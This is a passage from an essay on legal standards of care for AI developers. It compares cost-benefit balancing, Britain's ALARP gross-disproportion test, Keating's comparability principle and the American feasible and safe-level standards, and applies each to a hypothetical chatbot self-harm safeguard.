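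A defender of balancing can answer that better accounting would correct these errors. When nobody can price a harm, the analyst can at least work out how large it would have to be to change the result. The chatbot safeguard falls $36 million short, which is the value of about 50 years of healthy life at Kearsley's central figure. If the safeguard also prevented that much lost health each year among people who survive self-harm, it would pay for itself. A developer should have to make this check before rejecting a precaution. But the omissions are unlikely to cancel out. A developer knows what a safeguard costs from its own budget, whereas it may need years of research to learn how many people its product has hurt. Unless someone corrects for this, the calculation will tend to favor too little precaution.

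The objection about probabilities is harder to answer. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The probabilities in Ramakrishnan's example are assumptions. A real developer would have to rely on tests, analogies and expert judgment, and it could choose the estimates that made an expensive program look unnecessary.

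Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. The last step in that example costs $150 million, so it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $200 billion loss by at least 0.075 percentage points. On Ramakrishnan's figures, the reduction is 0.4 points, and the developer would still have to take the step if that estimate were five times too high. If it were ten times too high, the developer could refuse, and there would be no history of similar disasters to help it tell which estimate was right.

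## Counting safety for more than its dollar value

A developer that finds dollar balancing too permissive can keep the calculation and change only its last step. Balancing lets the developer refuse a precaution once its cost exceeds its dollar benefit. A weighted standard multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, a number greater than one, before comparing it with the cost. With a factor of 3, the developer must adopt a safeguard that prevents $10 million of expected harm if it costs $30 million or less. British regulators use a rule of this kind, which they trace to a 1949 mining case.

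### The mine roadway case

Mr Edwards was walking along an underground roadway in a coal mine when a section collapsed and killed him. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, his widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not "reasonably practicable".

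In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith said this phrase meant something narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could refuse the precaution only if it showed a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. In an ordinary negligence claim the injured person has to prove carelessness, but here the owner had to prove the disproportion, so doubtful evidence counted against the owner.

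The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats *Edwards* as the key case on duties to reduce risk "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It interprets "gross" as a bias toward safety. If several measures pass the test, a company must adopt the one that leaves the least risk, even if a slightly less protective one is much cheaper.

HSE also compares each option with the present situation, whereas the marginal Hand formula compares it with the next cheapest option. The choice of comparison can matter as much as the factor. In Ramakrishnan's example of three safety programs, the comprehensive program failed the marginal test when its price rose to $1 billion. Compared with having no program, however, it prevents $3.8 billion of expected loss. If the harm consisted of deaths, HSE's method would require a developer with no program to adopt the comprehensive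 one, even without giving safety extra weight.

### Which costs count

HSE ignores a company's ability to pay, so a start-up would owe the same precautions as Google DeepMind if their models posed the same risk. Its inspectors also scrutinise claims about lost income. If a safety measure only postpones production, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows the company to count as a cost roughly the interest on the delayed income, plus some operating costs. For example, oil left in the ground while workers repair a platform can still be sold later. An AI developer that delays a release by six weeks and then earns the same revenue could likewise count little more than six weeks' interest. Income from any customers it permanently lost to a competitor during the delay would be a real loss.

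HSE also lets a company count only its own costs, not those that fall on the public, and this rule would suit AI less well. A chatbot that refuses to answer medical questions may cost its developer almost nothing but leave its users much worse off. HSE does consider new dangers that a safety measure creates, and it would reject a measure that created more risk than it removed. But it would not count the inconvenience to millions of users whose harmless questions went unanswered. An AI regulator could adopt the disproportion factor and still count users' losses as costs.

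### The bands of risk

HSE divides risks of death into three bands, which HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets out as follows.

| Band | Annual risk to a worker | Annual risk to a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Between the limits | The company reduces the risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate |
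| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | HSE does not usually ask for more unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

"Tolerable" here means that society will put up with a risk for some benefit, provided someone controls it properly. HSE describes the limits as guidelines and says the upper ones rarely matter in practice, because most British industries keep risks well below them.

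The bands do not set the disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for it, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a disproportion becomes gross. HSE's inspectors use rules of thumb that go back to evidence it gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public it is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

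HSE adds a separate limit for disasters because it believes society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different kinds of risk. As a rough comparison, the comprehensive program in Ramakrishnan's example leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster equivalent to about 14,000 deaths. If that were an annual chance of actual deaths, it would be five times HSE's limit for a far smaller accident.

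### The chemical plant

HSE's checklist shows how to use the factor with the example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. The plant will run for 25 years, so its lifetime chance of exploding is about 1 in 4,000. HSE asks how much the company should be willing to spend to eliminate the risk.

| Harm prevented | People | Value per person | Expected benefit over 25 years |
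|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

A company that balanced costs in money alone could refuse any measure that cost more than £9,283. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, even for an explosion this serious, so it concludes that the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. A company that uses a smaller factor has to justify it. HSE applies the factor to every injury, including cuts and bruises that heal completely, but this makes little difference because deaths and permanent injuries account for 94 percent of the total.

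Suppose the only available measure costs £200,000, about 22 times its benefit. HSE would not find the company's case for refusing it compelling unless the company had already used cautious figures, because, as HSE points out, some estimates in these calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If an explosion were three times as likely as the company thought, the benefit would be nearly £28,000 and the company would have to spend up to about £280,000.

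### Lord Reid and the cricket ball

Two years after *Edwards*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered an ordinary negligence claim in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). A batsman at a Manchester cricket ground hit a ball over the fence, and it struck Bessie Stone on the road outside. Balls had reached the road about six times in some thirty years and had never injured anyone there. The Lords held that the club had not been negligent.

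Lord Reid reasoned that a reasonable person may disregard a very small risk after considering how likely a ball is to hit somebody and how serious the injury is likely to be. But he thought it wrong to consider "the difficulty of remedial measures". He wrote that if a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

Under ALARP, cost always counts, but it counts for less as the risk grows. Under Lord Reid's reasoning, cost is irrelevant once a risk is substantial, so a slight increase in risk could take a club from having no duty to do more to having to stop playing. He later made the rule for small risks stricter, explaining in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a 1966 case about an oil spill, that a reasonable person would ignore even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as considerable expense.

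Lord Reid asked how likely a ball was to hit anyone on the road, rather than how likely it was to hit Stone. By that measure, the risk from the invented chatbot is plainly substantial, since it contributes to 30 deaths a year. The safeguard would not be enough, because 24 deaths a year would remain. The developer would have to find a much better safeguard or withdraw the product from 300 million people. Under a weight that rises with the risk, the developer would not face that choice but would still have to pay for the available safeguard.

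### Deriving a factor of two

HSE's factors rest on practice and judgment. The American law professor Geistfeld (2001) tried to derive a factor from economics in *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle That Safety Matters More Than Money*. He began with two ways of pricing a risk. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to avoid the risk, as in the EPA's example of people paying $100 each for a little more safety. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to face it.

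Wealth limits how much people can pay to avoid a risk, but not how much they can demand to accept it. Someone facing certain death might give up everything they own to avoid it, yet no sum would persuade them to accept it. The two amounts can therefore differ greatly when the risk is large. Geistfeld accepts that they are about equal for small risks. In the chatbot example, even users in crisis face an annual risk of only 1 in 100,000, so the difference cannot by itself justify a large weight.

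His factor depends instead on what the victim is owed. He argues that people own their bodies, so anyone who endangers them without their consent should have to pay the price they would accept. Suppose a pedestrian would accept $30 to face a risk from a driver, and the driver could remove the risk for $50. Under dollar balancing, the driver may leave the risk in place because $50 is more than $30. But the pedestrian never receives the $30, and if the pedestrian is killed, no later payment can make up for it.

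Geistfeld would have the driver spend the money on safety. He imagines that the driver pays the pedestrian $30 and the pedestrian hands it back as a contribution to the precaution. The precaution now costs the driver only $20 more, which is less than the $30 risk it removes, so the driver owes it. In general, if B is the cost of the precaution and WTA is the pedestrian's willingness to accept, the driver owes the precaution whenever B − WTA is less than WTA, or equivalently, whenever B is less than twice WTA.

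An economist might prefer to let the driver balance costs and have the government compensate pedestrians through the tax system. Geistfeld replies that the government would need to know what each person would accept for each risk they face, which is impossible. Requiring more safety is a cheaper way to give pedestrians part of what they are owed. But the derivation has a gap. If the only available precaution cost $70, the driver would not have to take it, and the pedestrian would get neither the money nor the safety.

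### When the person at risk pays

Geistfeld limits the factor of two to risks that people have not agreed to, and he makes three exceptions:

- **The buyer bears the risk.** Customers pay for a product's safety features through its price, so the right question is what they would be willing to pay.
- **People endanger one another equally.** Two identical drivers each pay for precautions that protect the other, so in effect each is buying their own safety.
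- **The precaution protects many people at once.** If a driver endangers ten pedestrians, dollar balancing already adds up all ten of their prices. One pedestrian alone could demand precautions costing up to twice their own price, and the ten together could demand up to twenty times. Geistfeld regards the ordinary total of ten, near the middle of that range, as a fair compromise.

The exception for buyers covers much of what an AI developer sells, such as a chatbot subscription bought by someone who understands the risks. But Geistfeld's argument depends on well-informed choice, so it may not cover users in acute crisis. The exception also does not cover people who never used the product, such as a patient who dies because a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers.

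The exception for large groups is harder to accept. It works for the driver because looking out for ten pedestrians takes no more effort than looking out for one. It also works for a one-time improvement in a model's training, which protects every user at no extra cost. But if a safeguard's cost comes mainly from checking each conversation, the cost grows with the number of users, and a person in crisis gains nothing from there being millions of others. That person then has as good a claim to the factor of two as a lone pedestrian.

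This exception, which removes the extra weight when a precaution protects many people, also conflicts with HSE's view that an accident killing many people at once should get extra weight. Geistfeld's derivation therefore gives the least support to extra precaution against AI catastrophes, where the case for it is often thought to be strongest. A regulator that wants to give such cases extra weight needs a different argument, such as HSE's claim about society's aversion to disasters or Keating's argument about fairness.

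### The chatbot safeguard with a weight

The safeguard costs $120 million a year and its benefit is $84 million, so it becomes mandatory once the benefit is multiplied by more than about 1.43. With a factor of 2, the developer would have to pay up to $168 million for it, and with a factor of 10, up to $840 million, or $2.80 per user.

The result is fairly robust. If a life counts for only $6.6 million, the low HHS estimate, the cost is about three times the benefit, so a factor of 2 is too small and a factor of 10 is more than enough. The outcome under Geistfeld's own rule is less clear. The three million users in crisis could together claim precautions worth up to $168 million, but under his compromise for large groups they would get only the ordinary $84 million, and the safeguard would fail. The safeguard would pass if its cost grew with the number of users and those in crisis had not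 made an informed choice to accept the risk.

The risk band depends on whose risk the developer measures. The average risk across all users is broadly acceptable, but the risk to users in crisis falls in the tolerable band, where the developer has to keep reducing it. HSE's practice supports measuring the risk to users in crisis, because HSE assesses risk for hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to a hazard.

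HSE's experience with gas shows why. In the late 1990s, the public's annual risk of dying from the use of gas, averaged across Great Britain's population, was about 1 in 1.5 million, which was below HSE's limit for the lowest band. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk.

Even if a regulator used the average, British law would still require the developer to take reasonably practicable measures, because that duty continues in the lowest band. Under a rule that gave safety extra weight only above a threshold of significant risk, safety would get no extra weight in this case.

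### Is the factor arbitrary?

An economist can object that if $14 million is the right value for preventing a death, multiplying it by 2 or 10 must produce a wrong one, and if $14 million is too low, analysts should correct that figure. People's dislike of risk cannot justify the multiplier because, as Geistfeld acknowledges, the prices they would pay to avoid a risk or accept to bear it already reflect that dislike. A regulator free to choose any multiplier from 2 to 10 could also either require or excuse a $500 million chatbot safeguard.

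The rule has met similar criticism in Britain. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a court judgment that called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute's words. A 2025 review of nuclear regulation recommended that the test be what is proportionate to the risk. In March 2026 the government supported all 47 of the review's recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). The government also told Parliament that independent experts would review how the nuclear sector interprets the risk bands. HSE says it still relies on the bands and has not changed their principles.

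The best reply to the economist is that weighting safety by a factor of one is also a moral choice. Before analysts can price a risk that nobody agreed to, someone must decide whether victims have to pay for their safety or injurers have to pay for permission to endanger them. Geistfeld points out that cost-benefit analysis cannot settle this. Once a legislature decides that victims are entitled to payment, it has a reason to require extra precaution when nobody pays them.

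A regulator often does not need an exact factor either. The chatbot safeguard passes under any of HSE's rules of thumb, so people who disagree about whether the right number is 2, 3 or 10 can still agree that the developer owes it. Where the number matters, the regulator can publish it before knowing which safeguards it will require. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is also somewhat arbitrary, but drivers can follow it, and police cannot change it to suit the driver.

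HSE also argues that extra weight partly makes up for imprecise estimates. This is a good reason when a developer can estimate its costs well but its harms poorly, but it can lead to double counting. Geistfeld reports that the EPA's methods deliberately overstate cancer risks by a factor of at least seven. If a regulator applied a disproportion factor of 10 to such an estimate, it could require $70 of spending for each dollar of harm actually expected. A regulator should therefore decide whether its factor is meant to correct errors or to give safety priority, and should use cautious estimates only if the factor does not already allow for the errors.

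Large factors also become unaffordable if regulators apply them to everything. Geistfeld cites a 1990s calculation that spending the entire American national income on preventing fatal accidents would have provided only $55 million per life at risk. A factor of 10 would require up to $140 million per life today. Such a factor makes sense only for a limited class of serious risks that people have not agreed to bear.

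In *Between absolutism and efficiency* (2019), Keating raises a different objection, which applies however large the disproportion factor is. He argues that the standard of care should depend on how much the risk and the activity really matter, whereas what people would pay or accept measures their preferences, as a market would. A disproportion factor can require a developer to spend more on safety, but the developer can still refuse a lifesaving precaution if enough money is at stake.

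## Requiring every feasible precaution, or safety whatever the cost

Two standards in American federal law limit or remove a company's right to refuse a lifesaving precaution because of its cost. Under the feasible standard, when a risk is significant, cost is an excuse only if it would cripple the activity. Under the safe-level standard, cost is never an excuse, so an activity that cannot reach the safe level has to stop.

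The safe level usually demands the most precaution and dollar balancing the least, but Keating points out an exception. Suppose a model would bring $150 million in benefits and cause $200 million in expected harm even with every available safeguard. Dollar balancing requires the developer to withhold the model, since withholding is a precaution and the harm exceeds the benefit. The feasible standard may allow the release, because the only precaution left would end the activity.

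The New Jersey Supreme Court closed this gap for products in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*, a 1982 asbestos case. The court required a product's usefulness to outweigh its risk. Even then, the manufacturer had to reduce the risk as far as possible without hindering the product's use. An AI law built on feasibility would need a similar minimum.

### Which burdens can excuse a company

Keating imagines that equipment has fallen on a television technician during a broadcast to a billion people. Saving the technician's life would interrupt the show for half an hour. An analyst who added up what the viewers would pay to keep watching might get a larger figure than the value of one life. Keating thinks the broadcast must stop however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything remotely as serious as a life. If the rescue would paralyze other people, the number of people harmed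 would matter, since paralysis and death both devastate a life.

Under Keating's comparability principle, a burden excuses someone from a precaution only if it is comparable to the harm risked, meaning that it would damage a person's ability to lead a normal life about as badly. How much people would pay to avoid the burden is irrelevant. Keating adds up the losses within one person's life, so although skipping one drive to the shops is trivial, giving up all driving would be a severe hardship for most Americans. But he refuses to add up small losses across different people, because nobody experiences the total.

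In the chatbot example, the relevant burden is therefore 40 cents a year for each user, or each shareholder's loss if the company pays, rather than the $120 million total. A user who needed the chatbot for work and lost their job because of a safeguard would have a much stronger complaint.

Comparability also determines which of the two standards applies. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 limits pesticide residues to a safe level, however much of their crop farmers lose as a result. Keating defends this because in a country with plenty of food, a bigger harvest mostly means more wealth. The same rule could be wrong where people go hungry, because a bigger harvest there can be as urgent as avoiding disease.

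He reserves the feasible standard for activities such as refining petroleum, which a society cannot make safe and cannot easily live without. He admits that even here the comparison looks doubtful for a single worker, who can replace a job more easily than a life or limb. He answers that a society that closed cotton mills for this reason would, in fairness, have to close every similar industry, which would leave the workers worse off. That reasoning applies better to basic industries than to individual products, since a society can give up one dangerous product without giving up the others.

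### Cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

Breathing cotton dust can cause byssinosis, or brown lung, which can permanently disable people. By one estimate, about 35,000 current and former American cotton workers, or 1 in 12, had its most disabling form when OSHA set new limits on the dust in the 1970s.

A union asked for a dust limit of 100 micrograms per cubic meter of air. OSHA rejected it as beyond the industry's technological capabilities and chose 200 for yarn manufacturing, although it knew some workers would still fall ill. The industry had proposed 500, at which a quarter of the workers would have had the disease to some degree. For weaving, OSHA allowed 750, partly because dust controls there might not be feasible "even with massive expenditures by the industry".

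In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), known as the Cotton Dust case, the industry argued that OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. The Supreme Court held that Congress had already settled the matter by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. It was enough that the industry could comply and remain profitable and competitive in the long run.

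Lower courts had ruled that OSHA can set stricter limits than companies currently meet. In a 1978 case about coke ovens, a court upheld a limit that the most modern set of ovens met only a third of the time. Two years later, Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that OSHA could even impose limits that no plant had ever reached. The agency must give the industry reasonable time and present substantial evidence that companies working vigorously and in good faith can develop the technology.

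OSHA has to make a reasonable estimate of a rule's cost and show that it probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. A rule can be feasible even if it bankrupts some firms, such as one that lagged behind the rest in protecting its workers. But Wright thought it mattered whether a rule would leave too few companies in the industry, a concern that also arises with AI.

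### Clean air without regard to cost

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on air pollution at the level needed to protect public health, with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider the cost of implementing these limits when it sets them.

The challengers had argued that very strict limits could damage health, for instance by closing industries and impoverishing workers. The Court called this "unquestionably true" but said Congress had known it and addressed it elsewhere in the law. For example, the EPA could once waive a compliance deadline if adequate controls were unavailable and a plant's continued operation was essential to public health or welfare. The EPA can therefore decide how clean the air must be without considering cost, while other provisions deal with the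 hardship of getting there. An AI law could likewise fix the acceptable risk first and allow narrow emergency exceptions.

The Supreme Court has not overruled either decision, but it has since become more receptive to cost-benefit analysis. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), it held that the EPA had acted unreasonably by ignoring cost when it decided that regulating power plants' toxic emissions was "appropriate and necessary". Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, reads the ruling as apparently creating a presumption in favor of cost-benefit analysis. The Court did not require a formal analysis, and it distinguished *Whitman* because the air quality provision in that case left no room for considering cost.

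All three cases interpret particular statutes, and none binds AI developers. A legislature that wanted either stricter standard for AI would have to say so clearly, because a court might read a vague word such as "appropriate" as an instruction to consider cost.

### Do the stricter standards have a moral basis?

In *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010), the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner say that the feasible standard leads to too much regulation in some cases and too little in others, and that no moral theory justifies it. They argue that regulators should compare all the costs and benefits if the aim is to make people better off, and that a standard meant to respect people's rights would be odd if it let those rights give way when an industry would otherwise close. Keating quotes their conclusion that nobody has successfully devised "a theory of well-being that justifies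 feasibility analysis".

If two industries expose people to the same risk of death and could remove it at the same price, a rule requiring every feasible precaution makes a very profitable industry pay to do so but lets one that barely breaks even leave the risk in place. Nothing about the people in danger explains why those exposed by the less profitable industry should get less protection.

Keating first argues that cost-benefit analysis treats a company's decision about how much danger to impose on others as if it were a person's decision about their own safety. Someone buying a car can sensibly compare the price of side airbags with the added safety, because the same person pays and benefits. When a company endangers others, some people profit and different people die.

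In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating also argues that harms and benefits are not symmetrical, because a serious injury makes it harder to pursue almost any aim, whereas the value of most benefits depends on what a person wants to do. For example, exceptional hand-eye coordination is indispensable to a top tennis player but of little use to a law professor. Ordinary morality reflects this difference. A rescuer may break a drowning person's arm to save their life, but nobody may break a stranger's arm to inject a serum that would make them a genius.

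This is a good answer to the charge that the standards have no moral basis, but it does not explain why protection should depend on an industry's profit margin. Keating acknowledges a related weakness, which is that the feasible standard assumes an industry is worth its risks because it survives in the market. Market success shows only that an activity creates wealth. Black miners under apartheid accepted dangerous work in diamond mines because their alternatives were worse, which did not make the arrangement fair.

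As a remedy, Keating proposes holding an activity to the safe level if the people it endangers would be better off without it and nobody else would suffer a comparable loss. This would also resolve the case of the barely profitable industry, provided society could do without it. But Keating doubts that judges and regulators can reliably decide which industries should disappear, so in practice he often accepts the market outcome. In those cases, the inconsistency that Masur and Posner's criticism exposes would remain.

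The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects on more practical grounds that evidence-based regulation is impossible unless regulators assess both costs and benefits and use numbers wherever they can. Yet OSHA needed many numbers for its cotton dust rule, including disease rates, dust levels and compliance costs. Chen (2018) points out in *What's in a Number* that the essential feature of cost-benefit analysis is putting money values on things and adding them up, which is separate from quantification. A regulator can count deaths carefully without converting them into dollars.

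*Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law* (2024) argues that some theories that judge actions by their consequences can accommodate parts of Keating's view. For instance, a person could want the best overall outcome and still give extra weight to the losses of whoever fares worst. Keating's arguments count more heavily against maximizing wealth than against caring about consequences.

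### Three replies to Keating

The journal *Revus* published responses to Keating from the law professors Dan Priel, Mark Grady and Mark Geistfeld in 2019, and he replied to all three.

Priel (2019) doubts that societies put preventing harm first. He suggests that strict liability is about deciding who should bear losses, so it is not evidence of such a priority. People also respond to risk inconsistently, caring more about a known victim than an unidentified one and more about unusual dangers than familiar ones. Priel attributes these reactions to psychology and doubts that they track anything morally important.

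Keating agrees that societies do not consistently prioritize preventing harm, and accepts that people judge small chances of disaster badly. He claims only that the stricter standards are rationally defensible. This rebuts the accusation that they are irrational, but a legislature still needs a reason to choose them over balancing. Popular unease about pricing lives is weak evidence for them if people's reactions are as unreliable as both men believe.

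Priel also asks whether society should spend $500,000 on preventing car accidents or on preventing heart attacks. Keating finds the question misleading because nobody in particular faces that choice. A manufacturer that has injured someone with a defective product cannot discharge its duty by donating to the American Cancer Society, even if the donation would save more lives. This reply works well against an AI developer that defends skipping a safeguard by pointing to its medical research, but less well against a regulator, who does have to choose among rules. Keating accepts that if the government could require only one of two car safety devices, it would have good reason to prefer the one that saved more lives.

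Grady thinks courts decide whether someone was negligent mainly by cost-benefit analysis. One of his examples is *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), in which a power line broke in a storm and hit a telephone wire, sending a traumatic noise to a woman on the phone. She argued that the power company should have insulated its line or put a wire basket beneath it. The court rejected both ideas because they would have increased the danger of electrocution for people in the street. Grady calls this cost-benefit analysis, but Keating answers that the court compared two dangers to people and never weighed safety against money.

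Keating has the better reading of the court's reasoning, though he concedes that an economist might have reached the same result. The case shows how a regulator could reject an AI safeguard that caused more deaths than it prevented, without assigning a monetary value to any life.

Grady adds that juries have great freedom and sometimes excuse obvious carelessness, so the law in practice may not give safety priority. Keating replies that juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell what principle they applied. He also treats the choice between judge and jury as separate from the choice of standard. Both points are fair, but a strict standard may still do little for victims if juries can ignore it.

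Geistfeld (2019) argues in *Cost-benefit analysis outside of welfarism* that cost-benefit analysis does not depend on welfarism, the view that only people's welfare makes one state of affairs better than another. A society can first decide that people have a right to physical security, and then measure violations of that right by the compensation people would accept for them.

Keating accepts that the two ideas can be separated but objects that someone with a right to security could name any price or refuse to sell at all. If enough people refused, ordinary life would stop. Geistfeld could respond by asking what price people would agree to under fair conditions, though Keating finds no clear account of how to work that out. The objection is less damaging than Keating suggests, because his own standards also allow risks to be imposed on people who might refuse them, so he too has to ask what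 those people could reasonably accept.

His stronger objection is to using money as the measure. When children want to drive powerboats, he says, we should ask whether they urgently need to, not how much they would pay. Geistfeld's method produces a figure that a company can use, while comparability requires judgments on which reasonable people will differ. But comparability gives a clear answer when a small burden on each of many people would prevent deaths, as with the chatbot safeguard.

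### What would cripple an AI developer

Under the workplace tests, a developer could not refuse a safeguard simply because its own profits would fall. It would have to show that developers generally could not absorb the cost through lower profits, higher prices or reduced spending elsewhere. A very rich company could rarely show this for any single safeguard.

The activity that the feasible standard should protect is the supply of useful AI services, rather than the release of one particular model. Withholding a model always cripples its release, so under the narrower definition the standard could never require a developer to withhold one. Keating's discussion of the Volkswagen Beetle suggests the broader definition. Stricter safety rules helped drive the original Beetle off the American market, but people who wanted a small car could buy a safer one. Likewise, people who cannot use a withheld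 model can usually use an existing one. A model that offered the only treatment for a fatal disease would be different, because withholding it would also lead to deaths.

Whether a safeguard is feasible for a small company depends on how its cost grows with the number of users. If the chatbot safeguard always cost 40 cents per user, a startup with a million users would pay $400,000 a year. If it cost $120 million regardless of the number of users, the startup would have to close. One startup's failure would not make the rule infeasible, but a rule that only a few giant companies could afford might fail Wright's test by concentrating the industry. A regulator could require large developers to license their safeguards cheaply, or fund shared ones. Exempting small companies would be harder to justify, since a user in crisis is in just as much danger from a startup's chatbot.

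An open-weight project, which publishes its model's weights for anyone to use, may have no revenue to measure a precaution's cost against. The most effective precaution, keeping the weights on its own servers, would also mean the project was no longer open. Keating considers a similar case, in which motorcycles would be much safer if they enclosed the rider but would no longer be motorcycles. He accepts the danger largely because riders choose it and bear most of it themselves.

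That defense covers a hobbyist who runs an open model at home and risks only their own safety, but not releasing a model that could help a criminal kill strangers. The project would have to show that the public would lose something comparable to those lives if the weights stayed private. Access for researchers and freedom from a few large suppliers are real benefits, but hosted models could preserve part of them. If the risk of deaths were significant and the project could not reduce it in any other way, comparability would favor the safe level, and the project should not publish the weights.

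### Delay, rivals and wealth

Delay counts as a burden under the feasible standard, but it excuses a developer only if it threatens the activity. A six-week pause in training would fall far short of that. OSHA gives factories time to develop better controls because they are already operating and people depend on them. But a developer with an unreleased model can wait until the safeguard works.

Losing ground to rivals is harder to assess. A workplace rule binds every company in an industry, so careful companies do not lose customers to careless domestic competitors. A developer that takes precautions alone has no such protection and could fall permanently behind. Still, lost market share means lost money and influence, which are not comparable to death, and one developer's decline does not cripple the industry.

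The developer has a better argument if falling behind would lead to deaths because a less careful company would take its place. That sets one danger to people against another, as in *Cooley*, so even a strict standard should consider it. But every developer can make this claim about its rivals, so a developer making it should have to show that a competitor is likely to release a similarly dangerous model soon, and that its own lead would actually reduce the danger. Where the rivals are domestic, a common rule usually works better than letting each company cite the others. Foreign competition could still matter, since courts consider whether a rule would destroy an industry's competitive position.

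Whether the duty should grow with wealth depends on whose wealth it is. Keating's argument about pesticides implies that richer societies owe more safety, because paying for it takes less away from their urgent needs. The workplace tests similarly require more of richer industries. Under those tests, AI developers would owe more as their collective earnings grow, because they could afford safeguards that would once have crippled them.

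Tying the duty to each company's wealth is riskier. A rich developer could put its most dangerous product in a poorly funded subsidiary, and users would get less protection from the companies least able to compensate them. A better rule would set the same minimum for every developer whose product creates the same risk, based on what the industry can bear. A company could still be refused more time or a temporary exception because it can afford to comply, but no company would get a lower minimum because it is poor.

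### The verdict on the chatbot safeguard

The safeguard already exists and costs 1.2 percent of the developer's revenue, so it is technologically and economically feasible. Even a developer that was losing money could recover the whole cost by charging each user 40 cents a year. The developer therefore owes the safeguard if the risk is significant, as it is for users in crisis if the threshold for significance is 1 in a million a year. The cost of $20 million per life saved, which ruled out the safeguard under dollar balancing, does not change this conclusion.

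The safe level would require far more. With three million users in crisis, an annual risk of 1 in a million means three deaths a year.

| Situation | Deaths a year | Annual risk to a user in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30 | 1 in 100,000 |
| With the safeguard | 24 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Safe level at this threshold | 3 | 1 in 1 million |

After installing the safeguard, the developer would still have to prevent 21 more deaths a year or stop offering the chatbot to people in crisis. If it could not reliably identify those people, it might have to withdraw the chatbot from everyone. That demand would be reasonable for a chatbot that only entertains people, but much harder to defend for one that many users rely on for medical information they cannot get elsewhere. The feasible standard fits a medical chatbot of that kind better.

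The feasible standard has its own difficulty, because it can require further measures after the first safeguard is in place. Suppose another measure would cost $600 million a year and prevent one more death. Under a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could decline it, because it would have to spend at most $140 million for each life saved. The feasible standard would require the measure if the industry could bear the expense, which comes to $2 per user.

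Keating's principle supports that result because no user would lose anything comparable to a life. But the result becomes hard to accept if the same $600 million could prevent 20 other deaths among the chatbot's users. A regulator can avoid the worst such outcomes by letting the developer choose the combination of feasible measures that prevents the most deaths among the people it endangers. That would be consistent with Keating's view of the two car safety devices, and the developer would still have to spend the money.

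## Where the stricter standards depart from expected value

Some standards that demand more than cost-justified precaution abandon expected-value reasoning, while others keep it and change only the numbers used, though critics often say they all abandon it. A regulator needs to know which kind it has chosen, because abandoning expected value can produce paradoxes that changing the numbers cannot.

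### New values or a new rule

Cost-benefit analysis is expected value measured in money. An analyst could also score outcomes in lives or years of health, multiply each score by its probability and add up the results. A disproportion factor doesn't change the method, because a factor of 3 has the same effect as valuing each prevented death at $42 million instead of $14 million. HSE's extra concern about large accidents also fits the method, since an analyst can count an accident that kills ten people as 20 deaths. Under all these rules, halving the probability of a harm halves its weight, and a large enough benefit can outweigh any death.

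Four other rules depart from expected value:

- Small benefits to many people never add up to outweigh one person's death.
- Preventing harm takes priority over providing benefits, however large the benefits.
- A stricter duty applies once a risk crosses a threshold, and not before.
- The worst outcomes count for more than their probability.

Keating's standards use all of these except the last.

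The priority of harm restrains AI developers less than it might seem to. Keating defines harm as an impaired condition, so blindness is a harm even to someone born blind. A diagnostic model that prevents blindness therefore prevents harm, and its developer can weigh that against the injuries the model causes. Convenience and profit are only benefits, so avoiding harm takes priority over them. Keating also separates harm from loss. A company may bankrupt a competitor by making a better product but may not break the competitor's finger, although most people would rather have a broken finger than go bankrupt. Expected value weighs outcomes by how much people mind them, so it would rank the bankruptcy as worse. A developer that only counted each dollar of harm three times would still be using expected value.

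### Giving the worst outcome more weight

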